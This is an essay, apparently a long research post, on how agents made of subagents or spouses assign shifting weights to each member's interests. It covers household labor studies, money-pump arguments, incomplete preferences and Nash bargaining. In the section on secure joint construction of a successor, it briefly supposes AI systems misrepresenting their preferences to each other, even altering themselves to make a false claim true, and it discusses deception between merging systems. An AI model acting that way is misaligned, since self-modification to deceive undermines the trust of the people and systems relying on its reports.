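*Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate those two by looking for effects of past wages. It assumes that a spouse who gains Pareto weight takes more leisure and works less, while the other spouse works more. The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey that interviewed families every two years from 1999 to 2019. The sample was married couples in which both spouses worked, with 8,513 observations in the main regressions. The researchers controlled for the couple's income, wealth and consumption and for the partner's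 earnings, so that any remaining effect of past wages would reflect bargaining.

For both husbands and wives, a good wage shock in the previous survey period lowered a person's own hours. A good past shock to the wife's wage raised the husband's hours. The husband's past shock also had a positive estimated effect on the wife's hours, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effects were small. At average hours, a 10% shock to the wife's wage raised the husband's hours in the next period by about 0.2%. Still, the simplest version of the test rejected both full commitment and no commitment at the 0.1% level. A version that imposed more of the model's structure also clearly rejected full commitment, but the p-values for no commitment rose to between 0.025 and 0.052. When the researchers let the effects vary, many couples looked fully committed and others showed strong limited commitment.

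These tests could rule out the alternatives but couldn't reject limited commitment. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, fixed this by testing the directions of the effects. For example, if a past wage rise made a wife work more, history would matter, but in the opposite direction to what limited commitment predicts. They applied the test to 39,804 households in 15 European countries, using data from 2005 to 2019. Here are the p-values for four of the countries. A low value is evidence against the hypothesis.

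| | Full commitment | No commitment | No commitment, including directions | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.284 |
| Czech Republic | <0.001 | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.645 |
| Greece | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| United Kingdom | 0.498 | 0.381 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

The tests rejected full commitment at the 5% level in nine countries and at the 10% level in two more, but not in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia or the UK. They did not reject limited commitment in any country at the 5% level, though Greece came closest. In most countries, a 10% change in last period's wage changed current hours by at most 1% through the Pareto weights, but in Italy and Luxembourg the effect was about 3%.

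Passing these tests doesn't confirm limited commitment. The British data are too noisy to reject any of the hypotheses. In France, a past shock to the wife's wage significantly lowered the husband's hours, which is the wrong direction, yet limited commitment still passed with a p-value of 0.147. When the researchers added older shocks, which cut the sample by 60%, the Cypriot data rejected all three hypotheses.

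Flexible models of couples can also fit nearly any behavior. *Consume now or later?*, the study by Adams and colleagues that Millner and Heal cite, explained the choices of 98.4% of its sample by letting spouses differ somewhat in patience. Because the study had only a short run of data on each household, the close fit may be due more to the model's flexibility than to its accuracy about the couples.

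The wage tests also don't fully match the updating rule. The regressions explain how much hours have grown since the last period. Under the rule, a weight that jumped last period doesn't grow this period unless there is a new temptation. For example, A's weight rises to 2 in period 2 and is still 2 in period 3. Theloudis and colleagues predict a further effect because they replace the jumps with a smooth curve, which they consider a reasonable approximation if the jumps are small. In one specification, they estimate that the elasticity of the weight with respect to its own past value is only about 0.015, whereas it would be 1 if the weight simply stayed where it was. So the evidence against fixed weights is strong, and there is fair evidence that past shocks matter, but it isn't clear that the couples' weights move just enough and then stay put, as the rule requires.

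### From couples to parts of a mind

The studies show that a composite of two people often fails to act on fixed weights, and that economists can test claims about which histories matter. The same tests would be much harder to run on the parts of one person. They require a shock specific to one member, a benefit that an observer can assign to one member, and data from at least three periods. Spouses have separate wages and leisure, whereas the part of a person that wants to write and the part that wants to climb share the same income and free time.

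Theloudis and colleagues rely on the fact that a bargaining shift moves the spouses' hours in opposite directions, whereas greater wealth would tend to move them in the same direction. When one person divides a fixed amount of free time between climbing and writing, more climbing means less writing whatever the cause, so the opposite movement is not evidence of bargaining. It is also unclear what corresponds to divorce. A subagent's refusal to cooperate on a wet Saturday might, but nobody has a measure of what the subagent would get by refusing.

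The closest equivalent would be to give one part a temporary outside option. Suppose a friend offers to take the person climbing every Saturday for a month, whether or not their writing is done, and then moves away. If the person still climbs more than before after the friend leaves, the weights may have shifted in a bargain between the two parts. But a month of practice may also have made the person better at climbing and fonder of it, which would lead to the same behavior.

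## Can a trader exploit a composite whose weights move?

In the three-period example, a small benefit to A in period 1 counts the same as an equal benefit to B. In period 3, if A's outside option has appeared, it counts twice as much as an equal benefit to B. A trader might try to buy A's benefits from the composite in period 1, when they are cheap, and sell them back in period 3, when they are more expensive. The composite would then pay for something it already had, which philosophers usually take as a sign that an agent's preferences are inconsistent.

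The scheme works only if the composite fails to anticipate how its weights will move. A composite that does anticipate this charges the later price from the start. Unlike a single agent, though, it still leaves some gains unused and can end up worse off when someone offers one of its subagents a new option.

### How money pumps work

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic dealing with a corrupt dean. The academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

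This is a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable at the time but leave the agent certainly worse off. It counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent knows in advance what the trader will offer, since anybody can lose to a trader who knows more. What happens then depends on how the agent plans:

- A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether it will later want to depart from it.
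- A sophisticated chooser works backwards. It predicts what it would do at the last offer, uses that to decide about the offer before, and so on.
- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where it would otherwise choose differently.

The dean's first scheme fails against a sophisticated academic, who foresees that as an associate professor they would pay to become a full professor again. Accepting the associate post would therefore leave them where they started with less money, so they stop at the assistant post.

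But the dean can change the order. He first offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, he will offer the associate post at no charge, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. The academic would accept the last offer, so refusing the second means becoming an assistant professor. They would rather be an associate professor, so they would accept the second offer. But they would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor than become an associate one, so they accept the first. Because their preferences run in a circle, they pay $20 to keep the post they already had, even though they foresee every offer.

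The composite's preferences don't run in a circle at any one date. They only change between dates, so foresight may be enough.

### Trading tokens with A and B

Suppose an A-token gives A one small unit of utility at the end of period 3, and a B-token does the same for B. The tokens are worthless unless A's outside option appears. A loses its tokens if it leaves.

In period 1, a trader offers the composite 1.1 B-tokens for an A-token. In period 3, if the option has appeared, the trader will offer to sell the A-token back for 1.8 B-tokens. A naive composite judges each trade by its current weights. These are 1:1 in period 1, so it sells. In period 3 they are 2:1, so an A-token seems worth two B-tokens and it buys. A then has its token back, and B has lost 0.7 tokens. (A can predict the second trade, so the first gives it no new reason to leave between the two.) If the option doesn't appear,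 the trades change nothing, so the composite sometimes loses and never gains.

Neither subagent would make both trades alone, because A loses on the first and B loses on the second. In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) similarly distinguish between arbitrage against one player and arbitrage against a group, which requires dealing with two or more players at once.

A sophisticated composite refuses the first trade. It foresees buying the token back at a loss, but a better reason is that A's participation constraint in period 2 covers everything A will get in periods 2 and 3, including the token. Without the token, A is one unit short of what it needs to stay, and the composite has to make up the difference by giving A more of the good. At shares of two thirds and one third, giving A a small amount of utility this way reduces B's utility by twice as much. Selling the token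 for 1.1 B-tokens would therefore leave A no better off and B 0.9 worse off. The composite needs at least two B-tokens for an A-token in period 1, just as it does in period 3, so the trader has no change in price to exploit.

| | Period 1 | Period 3 | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sells for 1.1 | Buys back for 1.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Resolute, but plans at 1:1 | Sells for 1.1 | Refuses to buy | 0 | −0.9 |
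| Foresees its effective weights | Refuses to sell | Has nothing to buy | 0 | 0 |

The resolute composite in the second row avoids the pump but does worse than the naive one. It sold too cheaply, and keeping to its plan stops it from correcting the mistake.

By contrast, a token that pays out in period 1 can't affect whether A stays in period 2, so an A-token of this kind is worth one B-token. Utility for A in period 1 and utility for A in period 3 are different goods to the composite, and it can coherently price them differently, just as a shopper can coherently pay more for strawberries in winter. An A-token that pays out in period 3 on both branches is worth 1.5 B-tokens in period 1, halfway between the 2 and the 1 that it may be worth after the coin lands. Its price will move, but a trader can't predict the direction.

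The same reasoning applies to any list of offers the composite knows about in advance, including a version of the dean's second scheme. The composite chooses the self-enforcing plan with the highest sum at its initial weights. As long as the offers don't change what A or B could get by leaving, refusing them all and carrying on as before is still self-enforcing. A plan that pays for what the composite could have kept for free leaves one subagent with less and the other with no more, so its sum is lower and the composite won't choose it.

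### Is the composite just being resolute?

In period 3 the composite gives A two thirds, although its initial weights would favour an equal split. This looks like resolute choice, which Gustafsson considers in six versions in *Money-Pump Arguments* and rejects as a defence against money pumps. In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan against its current preference. Gustafsson replies that this is irrational, because whatever made the plan attractive no longer matters once the agent prefers to deviate. In another version, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. He argues that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape a pump, something was wrong with the original ones.

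These objections depend on the assumption that only what can still happen should matter. Benjamin made the same assumption when he told his mother to toss the coin again. Gustafsson calls it Decision-Tree Separability. In his money pumps, the agent's preferences also stay the same from the first offer to the last.

The composite can't satisfy both conditions. If its initial weights determine its preferences, its choice in period 3 depends on an option that is no longer available. If its effective weights determine them, its preferences have changed since period 1. So his arguments don't show that a trader could pump it, though he could reply that violating separability is irrational in itself. This reply has some force for one person, since nobody else has a claim on the old plan. It seems much weaker for the composite, because A is still there in period 3, stayed because of what it would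 get under the plan, and will refuse any change that makes it worse off.

### If A can leave with its tokens

So far we have assumed that A loses its tokens if it leaves. If A can take them along, an A-token makes leaving and staying more attractive by the same amount, so it no longer helps to keep A in the composite. An A-token is then worth only one B-token in period 1. In period 3, when A can no longer leave, an A-token that the composite buys for A is worth two B-tokens, because A gets it only if it stayed.

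The sophisticated composite now makes the same two trades as the naive one, selling the A-token for 1.1 B-tokens and buying it back for 1.8. While the trader holds the token, A has less to leave with, so the composite can keep A with a slightly smaller share of the good. A ends up one unit worse off than if the composite had refused to trade. B loses 0.7 units on the tokens but gains 2 from its larger share, so it is 1.3 units better off. At the initial weights of 1:1, the weighted sum of their utilities rises by 0.3. The trades look like a money pump to an observer who sees only the tokens, but the composite in effect gives up 0.7 B-tokens to have the trader hold the A-token while A is tempted to leave.

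An observer would therefore need to know who can leave with what before concluding that a composite is losing money to a trader.

### A trader who bids for A

In the original example, A's option appears by chance. Suppose instead that it appears only if a trader offers A the equivalent of a two-thirds share in periods 2 and 3. Without the offer, A and B get half each. If the trader makes it, the composite matches it, so A stays and the trader never has to deliver anything. A gains about 0.58 and B loses about 0.81. At weights of 1:1, the composite is about 0.24 worse off.

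The trader can therefore ask for some of the good in return for not making the offer. The composite would give up as much as 5.7% of the good in both periods. A would prefer to receive the offer, but A has no better alternative until the trader makes it, so a plan that includes this transfer is self-enforcing.

A single expected-utility maximizer with fixed preferences would pay nothing here, because an extra option can't hurt an agent that can ignore it. The composite can't ignore an option that belongs to A. This is closer to extortion than to a money pump, since the trader profits from being able to do harm, not from any inconsistency in how the composite values things. But I think it is a more serious weakness than the token trade, because foresight doesn't remove it and the trader only needs to be able to make A a credible offer.

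### The price of commitment

The composite also misses a gain that binding promises would allow. Under the best self-enforcing plan, A's and B's shares depend on whether A's option appears, although the amount of the good doesn't. Both dislike this risk. If they could bind themselves in period 1, they could agree that A always gets 0.550 of the unit and B always gets 0.450. A's expected utility would still be about −1.79, while B's would rise from −2.48 to −2.40, a gain worth about 3% of B's share in each period.

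Without binding promises this agreement fails. When the option appears, A would do better to take it than to accept 0.550 twice.

An outside enforcer who could hold A to its promise could charge B up to about 0.013 of a unit per period for the service. At that price, both subagents would be exactly as well off as they are under the self-enforcing plan. The enforcer can sell the service only once, because A is then already bound. Nobody loses by the deal, so it isn't a money pump.

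Gustafsson counts only exploitation, not a missed gain like this one, as a sign of irrationality, because some problems force every agent to pass up a sure gain. In one of his examples, a trader offers more and more money in an endless series of trades, but anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping one step later.

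He also explains why a group might have an excuse that a single agent lacks. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This can happen even if both players are rational, because they want different things. But the agent in his money pumps has the same preferences at every step and knows its earlier choices, so it should be able to cooperate with itself. A and B are like the two players. Each takes every gain it can secure, and the waste comes from promises that A can't make.

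### Would contracts turn subagents into one agent?

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses this distinction between being exploitable and missing gains to argue that a group can be efficient in one sense without having a utility function. Suppose a committee of two changes its pizza topping only if both members agree, and one wants pepperoni while the other wants mushroom. The committee will keep whichever topping it has. Nobody can lead it through a cycle of changes, because it never accepts a change that either member dislikes. But no utility function over toppings describes it, because its choice between pepperoni and mushroom depends on which it already has.

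Wentworth traces such behaviour to a hidden state, something inside the system that depends on its past and that outsiders don't see. In a financial market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Two markets with the same prices may respond differently to an offer because different traders have become rich. The traders won't hand their wealth back to restore an earlier distribution, so nobody can exploit the difference. The effective weights play much the same role in the composite, where A won't agree to return to 1:1 in period 3.

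Four years later, Wentworth changed position. *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a committee have a reason to sign a contract that gives the committee complete preferences. In its pizza example, John values mushroom at 2, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 3, while David values them at 1, 3 and 2. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

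Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, somebody will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, somebody will offer them pepperoni. With the vetoes, John expects 1.5 and David expects 2. If they both give up their vetoes in advance, they will accept whichever trade they are offered. They are then equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, instead of mushroom or anchovy, and each expects 0.5 more.

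If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, the same contract would hurt David, who would lose anchovy too often. They can avoid this by randomizing when they sign, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The probability of anchovy again stays the same, at 3/4, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other quarter of cases. Each of them expects to gain 0.25 from the contract.

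The essay claims more generally that whenever a system has a preference between two options but none between either of them and a third, some randomized contract of this kind makes the subagents better off. Only systems without such gaps are stable, and those have a utility function. The essay adds that a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging the contract. Economists who believe that a market doesn't act like a single agent therefore have to explain why nobody has become rich by selling such contracts.

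One answer is that arranging a contract doesn't enforce it. John loses a unit of utility if they accept the anchovy, and David loses one if they accept the pepperoni. If there is only one pizza and either of them can still veto the offer, he will, and the contract achieves nothing. *Why Not Subagents?* assumes that the subagents can sign arbitrary contracts, and in that case its conclusion seems right to me when they have the same beliefs. A and B would also sign a binding contract if they could. Their agreement of 0.550 to 0.450 would maximize a weighted sum with fixed weights of about 1.22:1. The weights are unequal because B has to compensate A for giving up the chance to leave.

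If A and B can't bind themselves, they still have an incentive to sign the best contract that both will keep, which is the self-enforcing plan with its moving weights. The incentive to contract therefore leads to one fixed utility function only where enforcement is available. A person who could enforce a contract would earn more than one who could only draft it.

The essay lists other gaps in the argument. A pizza's value may change as the chances of trading it change, so the contract may have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no randomization probabilities that both find attractive.

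### Incomplete preferences without a pump

A separate reply denies that an agent needs complete preferences. Someone might have no preference between a picnic and going bowling, and still have none after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more. Bales, Cohen and Handfield use this example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* to show that lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. An indifferent person would prefer bowling once the picnic cost ten cents more. Someone who lacks a preference might swap the picnic at the lower price for bowling, then swap bowling for the picnic at the higher price, and end up ten cents worse off.

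Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that nothing compels the person to make the second swap. They can follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. They have turned down the cheap picnic, so they won't accept the expensive one. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

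The essay's title is aimed at a common claim about advanced AI, that theorems show any agent is exploitable unless it maximizes expected utility. Thornley reviews the theorems people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, connects the four axioms to expected utility but is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they rely on further assumptions that may be false.

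Gustafsson would say that the policy violates separability, because the cheap picnic is gone by the second swap and it shouldn't matter that the person once had it. He also constructs a pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to pay. It relies on a rule of precaution that forbids any choice that could lead to something worse than the agent has now and can't lead to anything better. But an agent that can count on itself to follow Thornley's policy doesn't need that precaution. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what capable agents will do. For Thornley's purpose, it is enough that the policy is available and has no downside.

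Defenders of the contract argument object that real agents don't know which trades are coming. This objection seems weak, since an agent can apply the policy to its expectations by treating an uncertain future offer as a lottery. Others have proved a version of the result that holds for decision problems of any size and covers agents that overlook some of what might happen. Such an agent may make a bad choice, but so could an agent with complete preferences that overlooks the same possibilities.

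The reply works less well for a committee than for one agent. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that somebody will offer them anchovy now and pepperoni afterwards. A single agent with the committee's incomplete preferences could accept anchovy and then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni, since it considers neither worse than mushroom. But if John and David hold vetoes, David will veto the trade from anchovy to pepperoni. John can foresee this, so he vetoes the first trade. They end up with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Nobody has exploited them, but they have missed a sure gain because David can't promise to give up the anchovy.

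The composite of A and B is in the same position. Its preferences after any history are complete, so it doesn't need Thornley's policy. Like the agent that follows the policy, it avoids exploitation by remembering something about its past. But memory doesn't give it the commitment it lacks.

### Building a successor that neither can leave

If the problem is that A can leave, the subagents could try to build a system that A can't leave. One proposal is Tim Freeman's secure joint construction. Two AI systems want to merge, but neither can be sure what the other's program does. They jointly supervise the construction of a new system, so that both can see which program it runs. The old systems then hand over all their resources and shut down. If the new program maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, the new system is an expected-utility maximizer, and neither old system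 remains to break the agreement.

This would replace the outside enforcer for A and B, but they have to do it before the coin lands. After that, the effective weights never move again, so neither can gain from a successor unless the other loses. A also has to hand over whatever would let it take the outside option. If the option depends on something A can't transfer, such as a personal relationship, the successor may have to do without the option.

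Critics argue that the proposal suits systems whose goals are written out in their programs, since a designer can add the utility functions together. If a system is a neural network that nobody can interpret, they say, watching its construction reveals little about its goals, and nobody knows how to write down the sum of the utility functions.

The merger also rewards misrepresentation. For example, a system might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then change itself to make the claim true. The supervised construction would copy the new anger. In the three-period example, A could instead exaggerate its prospects. If A persuades B that the outside option is certain to appear, A can demand a constant share of at least 0.606, when 0.550 would be enough to compensate it for its real prospects.

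Defenders reply that the parties could investigate each other's histories, including how each system was trained, and base the merger on what they find. Critics doubt that this would help much between equals, because a system better at detecting deception is probably also better at deceiving. Defenders answer that systems may find it worthwhile to develop ways of revealing their workings to each other, if both sides do so. They cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union are said to have left some of each other's spies in place so that each side could learn from its own spies that no attack was under way.

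It is still unclear whether such mergers will be practical. But the composite's moving weights depend as much on how A and B can commit themselves as on what they want. Parts of a human mind can't shut down and hand everything to a successor. The closest they come is a partial commitment, as when the part that wants to save puts money where the part that wants to travel can't reach it for a year.

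Even with a perfectly secure process, A and B would have to agree on the successor's weights. A needs a constant share of at least 0.550 to be as well off as under the self-enforcing plan. B needs at least 0.437, so A's share can be at most 0.563. Any share for A between 0.550 and 0.563 is better for both than having no successor, but A wants the highest share in that range and B wants A to have the lowest.

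## How does Nash bargaining set the weights, and when does it reset them?

A and B still have to choose the successor's constant share for A, somewhere between 0.550 and 0.563. The best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they get without agreement. Here it gives A a share of about 0.557, which raises A's expected utility by about 0.035 and B's by about 0.044 compared with the self-enforcing plan.

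A successor with fixed weights would choose this share if the weights were about 1.26:1, the inverse ratio of the two gains. The ratios match because the Nash solution always maximizes a weighted sum in which each party's weight is one over its gain. Nash bargaining therefore sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify, but only for one bargain at a time. If the parties bargain again after something has changed, they generally get new weights, even if nobody was about to leave.

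### The product rule and its weights

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can help each other in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, know each other's tastes and bargain equally well. If we set each party's utility without agreement at zero, his solution rests on four conditions:

- Efficiency: they don't settle on an outcome if another is better for both.
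- Symmetry: if swapping the parties' utilities leaves the feasible set unchanged, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would pick an outcome from a large set, they also pick it from any smaller set that contains it.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant makes no difference to what they agree on.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, Nash scaled the utilities so that the feasible point with the highest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, moving slightly towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product above 1, and convexity makes that move feasible. So the feasible set fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line u1 + u2 = 2. If every point in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry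 would select (1, 1). By the third condition, removing the extra points doesn't change that choice.

On these scales, the solution maximizes u1 + u2, with equal weights. Converting back to the original scales divides each party's utility by its gain at the solution, so the weights become

w1 = 1/(gain of party 1) and w2 = 1/(gain of party 2).

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects, and the utility of several objects is the sum of their separate utilities. In the best bargain, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5, a ratio of 5:12. With these weights, each object goes to the person whose weighted utility for it is higher. The ball goes to Jack, although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because 1 × 12 is more than 2 × 5.

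Now suppose Jack never had the pen, which was worth 10 to Bill, so Bill has much less to gain from trading. Each can now expect a gain of 4.5 (with a lottery over the whip), and the weights are 1:1. The ball now stays with Bill, although both value it as before. The weights therefore depend on all the other goods available to trade, as well as on what each party would have without a deal. Sen's objection to weights that depend on the utilities they multiply fully applies here.

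The third condition is the most controversial. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash had misgivings about it by 1953, and that other critics thought some ways of shrinking the set should count against one party. Suppose two people with linear utility can divide one unit however they like and settle on half each. If a new rule then bars the first person from getting more than half, the Nash solution is still half each. The first person now gets the most they can, while the second gets half of their maximum.

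### Choosing first and finding the weights afterwards

Bill and Jack can't know the ratio 5:12 before they bargain, because it depends on the gains they agree on. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, raised this problem with the advice to maximize a weighted sum of one's values. To find the weights, a person may first have to find an efficient outcome that is acceptable under all their values. By then they have already done the optimizing, and the weighted sum only describes the result.

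One reply is that people can reuse weights. A formula fitted to a doctor's past diagnoses may do better on new patients than the doctor does, because it leaves out the mistakes the doctor makes when tired. This works if the weights stay the same from one problem to the next, but Nash's weights change. If Bill and Jack kept the 5:12 weights when bargaining without the pen, Bill would gain 2 and Jack 6, while a fresh bargain gives them 4.5 each. They can keep one pair of weights by treating all the problems they might face as one large bargain, but then it matters whether they bargain before or after they learn which problem they have.

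### Before or after the draw

Suppose A and B now have linear utility and will face one of two problems, each with probability 1/2. In the first, they can reach any nonnegative utilities with uA + uB ≤ 1. In the second, the constraint is uA/4 + uB ≤ 1. If they don't agree, both get zero.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They bargain after the draw | (1/2, 1/2) | (2, 1/2) | (1.25, 0.5) |
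| They bargain in advance | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (2, 0.5) |

Bargaining in advance is better for A and no worse for B. Each unit of utility A gains takes a whole unit from B in problem 1 but only a quarter of a unit in problem 2, so it makes sense for A to collect everything in problem 2. This plan maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities under any fixed ratio of weights between 1:1 and 1:4. If they bargain afresh in each problem, the outcomes maximize that sum only with weights of 1:1 in problem 1 and 1:4 in problem 2, so no single pair of weights works for both outcomes.

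But once the problem is drawn, the party that does badly under the plan will want to reopen the deal. In problem 1, A gets nothing under the plan but could get 1/2 from a new bargain. B is in the same position in problem 2. If refusing the plan ends all cooperation, A gets zero either way in problem 1 and has no reason to refuse. If refusing leads to a new bargain, A and B can each get 1/2 in problem 1 by refusing, so (1/2, 1/2) is the only division both will accept. By the same reasoning, they will both accept only (2, 1/2) in problem 2, so the advance agreement has no effect.

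In an intermediate case, suppose a party can get 0.2 by leaving in its bad problem, which leaves the other party with nothing. Suppose also that if they don't agree in advance, they never will. The Nash solution among the self-enforcing plans is then (0.2, 0.8) in problem 1 and (3.2, 0.2) in problem 2, an average of (1.7, 0.5). As the value of leaving rises from 0 to 0.5, A's average falls steadily from 2 to 1.25.

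If A and B face a new draw every period, and a refusal to follow their plan leads to fresh bargaining from then on, they could sustain a plan that gives (0, 1) in problem 1 and (3.6, 0.1) in problem 2 with a discount factor of 0.9. In problem 2, B expects a total of 5.05 from staying with the plan, but only 5 from bargaining afresh from then on. Both do better on average under the plan than if they always bargained afresh.

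### Myerson's two theorems

Could some other solution make the timing irrelevant? Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, answered this for procedures that choose a point from every convex set of utilities, where anyone's utility can always be lowered. He proved two theorems:

1. If a procedure is efficient and linear, it is utilitarian. Linear means that choosing before the uncertainty resolves gives everyone exactly the average of what they would get by choosing afterwards. Utilitarian means that the procedure maximizes a weighted sum with the same weights in every problem.
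2. If a procedure is efficient, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and is concave, it is either utilitarian or egalitarian. Concave means that choosing in advance never gives anyone less than that average. Egalitarian means that the procedure equalizes gains on some fixed scale.

The first theorem reaches much the same conclusion as Harsanyi's, that the weights are fixed, but from a different assumption. Harsanyi assumes that the group ranks lotteries coherently, while Myerson requires only that the timing of the group's choice not matter.

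The Nash solution has no fixed weights, so by the first theorem it can't be linear, and the two-problem example confirms this. It is efficient and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, because it doesn't depend on the scales that either would need. By the second theorem, it therefore can't be concave, so there must be cases where somebody does better by waiting.

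Neither party loses by bargaining early in the two-problem example, but A does if problem 1 stays the same and problem 2 becomes a windfall, in which A can have up to 4 and B up to 1 with no conflict between them. If they wait for the draw, they get (1/2, 1/2) or (4, 1), an average of (2.25, 0.75). If they bargain in advance, the solution is (2, 1). A's windfall makes its expected gain large and its weight small, so B gets everything in problem 1. A would therefore prefer to bargain after the draw.

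### A solution that never rewards delay

In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (1981), Perles and Maschler sought to remove this incentive with a solution under which the parties would always rather agree at once than wait for the uncertainty to resolve. Their solution is superadditive, meaning that if the parties settle two problems together, each gets at least the sum of what it would get by settling them separately. Rosenmüller (2004), in *The Maschler-Perles Solution*, describes it as the only superadditive solution that also adjusts in the usual way when the parties' utility scales change.

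For a frontier made of straight pieces, the solution is the point halfway along the frontier when each piece's length is defined as the square root of the product of its width and height. When A and B bargain in advance in the two-problem example, the frontier runs from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) and then to (2.5, 0). The two pieces have lengths 1 and 0.5, so the halfway point is three quarters of the way along the first piece, at (1.5, 0.625).

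| | Two-problem example: wait | Two-problem example: in advance | With the windfall: wait | With the windfall: in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1.25, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (2.25, 0.75) | (2, 1) |
| Perles–Maschler | (1.25, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.625) | (2.25, 0.75) | (2.25, 0.75) |
| Fixed weights of 1:2 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Under the Perles–Maschler solution, both parties gain by agreeing early in the first case, and neither loses by it in the second. This doesn't contradict Myerson, because the solution doesn't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

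Perles (1982), in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games*, proved that the super-additive solution's axioms can't all hold with three parties, which also limits its use for composites with many parts. Thomson remarks that the solution has played no role in the recent literature. It also gives people a reason to sign early, but not to keep the agreement afterward. In problem 1 of the two-problem example, A still gets nothing under the advance agreement and would like to reopen it.

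### When an old agreement stops being the Nash agreement

A Nash agreement can go out of date even without uncertainty. Haurie (1976), in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution*, raised this problem for games in which players continuously control something that changes over time, such as a stock of fish. If the players follow a plan chosen by the Nash solution at the start, they may later reach a point where the rest of the plan is no longer the Nash solution to their current situation.

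For example, a cook and an investor, both with linear utility, might run a restaurant for two years and divide 10 units of profit each year. At the start, neither can earn anything alone, so the Nash solution gives each of them 10 in total, perhaps as 5 a year. By the second year, the cook will have built a reputation and could earn 6 alone, while the investor could still earn nothing. The Nash solution for that year gives the cook 8 and the investor 2. The cook would even prefer leaving to accepting the promised 5.

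They can solve this by changing when each is paid. If the cook gets 2 in the first year and 8 in the second, each still gets 10 in total, and a new bargain in the second year would change nothing. Petrosyan and Yeung give a general formula of this kind in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*. In every period, each player receives an equal share of its total gain, plus the amount by which its prospects without cooperation fall during that period. The cook would pay in 1 during the first year and receive 11 in the second, while the investor would receive 5 each year. This keeps both from leaving, but the second year's payments add up to 16, so the two would have to save 6 from the first year and make sure that neither could take the money and leave.

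Rescheduling loses no value here because utility is linear. With log utility, moving a large payment into one period wastes some of its value, as it did when A needed 8/9 of the good in period 2. *On a class of linear-state differential games* (Hoof, 2020) identifies games in which the difficulty never arises. Any agreement that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and renegotiating it later would give the same agreement. But the players may only agree on strategies that stay constant over time.

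### Resetting compared with updating

If rescheduling isn't enough, the players can let the weights change. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency*, studies players who can reopen the Nash bargain at every moment. If a breakdown would end cooperation for good, player i's weight in the current state is

(bargaining power of i) / (value of cooperation to i − value of non-cooperation to i).

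The denominator is how much subagent i still stands to gain, so the weights change whenever the subagents' remaining gains change in different proportions. Under the updating rule, a better outside option doesn't change the weights until a subagent would rather leave. Under Nash bargaining, no subagent reaches that point, because its weight grows without limit as its remaining gain approaches zero.

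The three-period example with log utility shows how large the difference can be. Suppose "almost nothing" means a 1% share per period. If A's outside option appears, the possible outcomes from period 2 onward are as follows.

| | A's share in period 2 | A's share in period 3 | A's utility over both periods | B's utility over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating rule | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.81 | −2.20 |
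| New Nash bargain in period 2, binding in period 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.23 | −4.44 |
| New Nash bargain in each period | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.71 | −4.58 |

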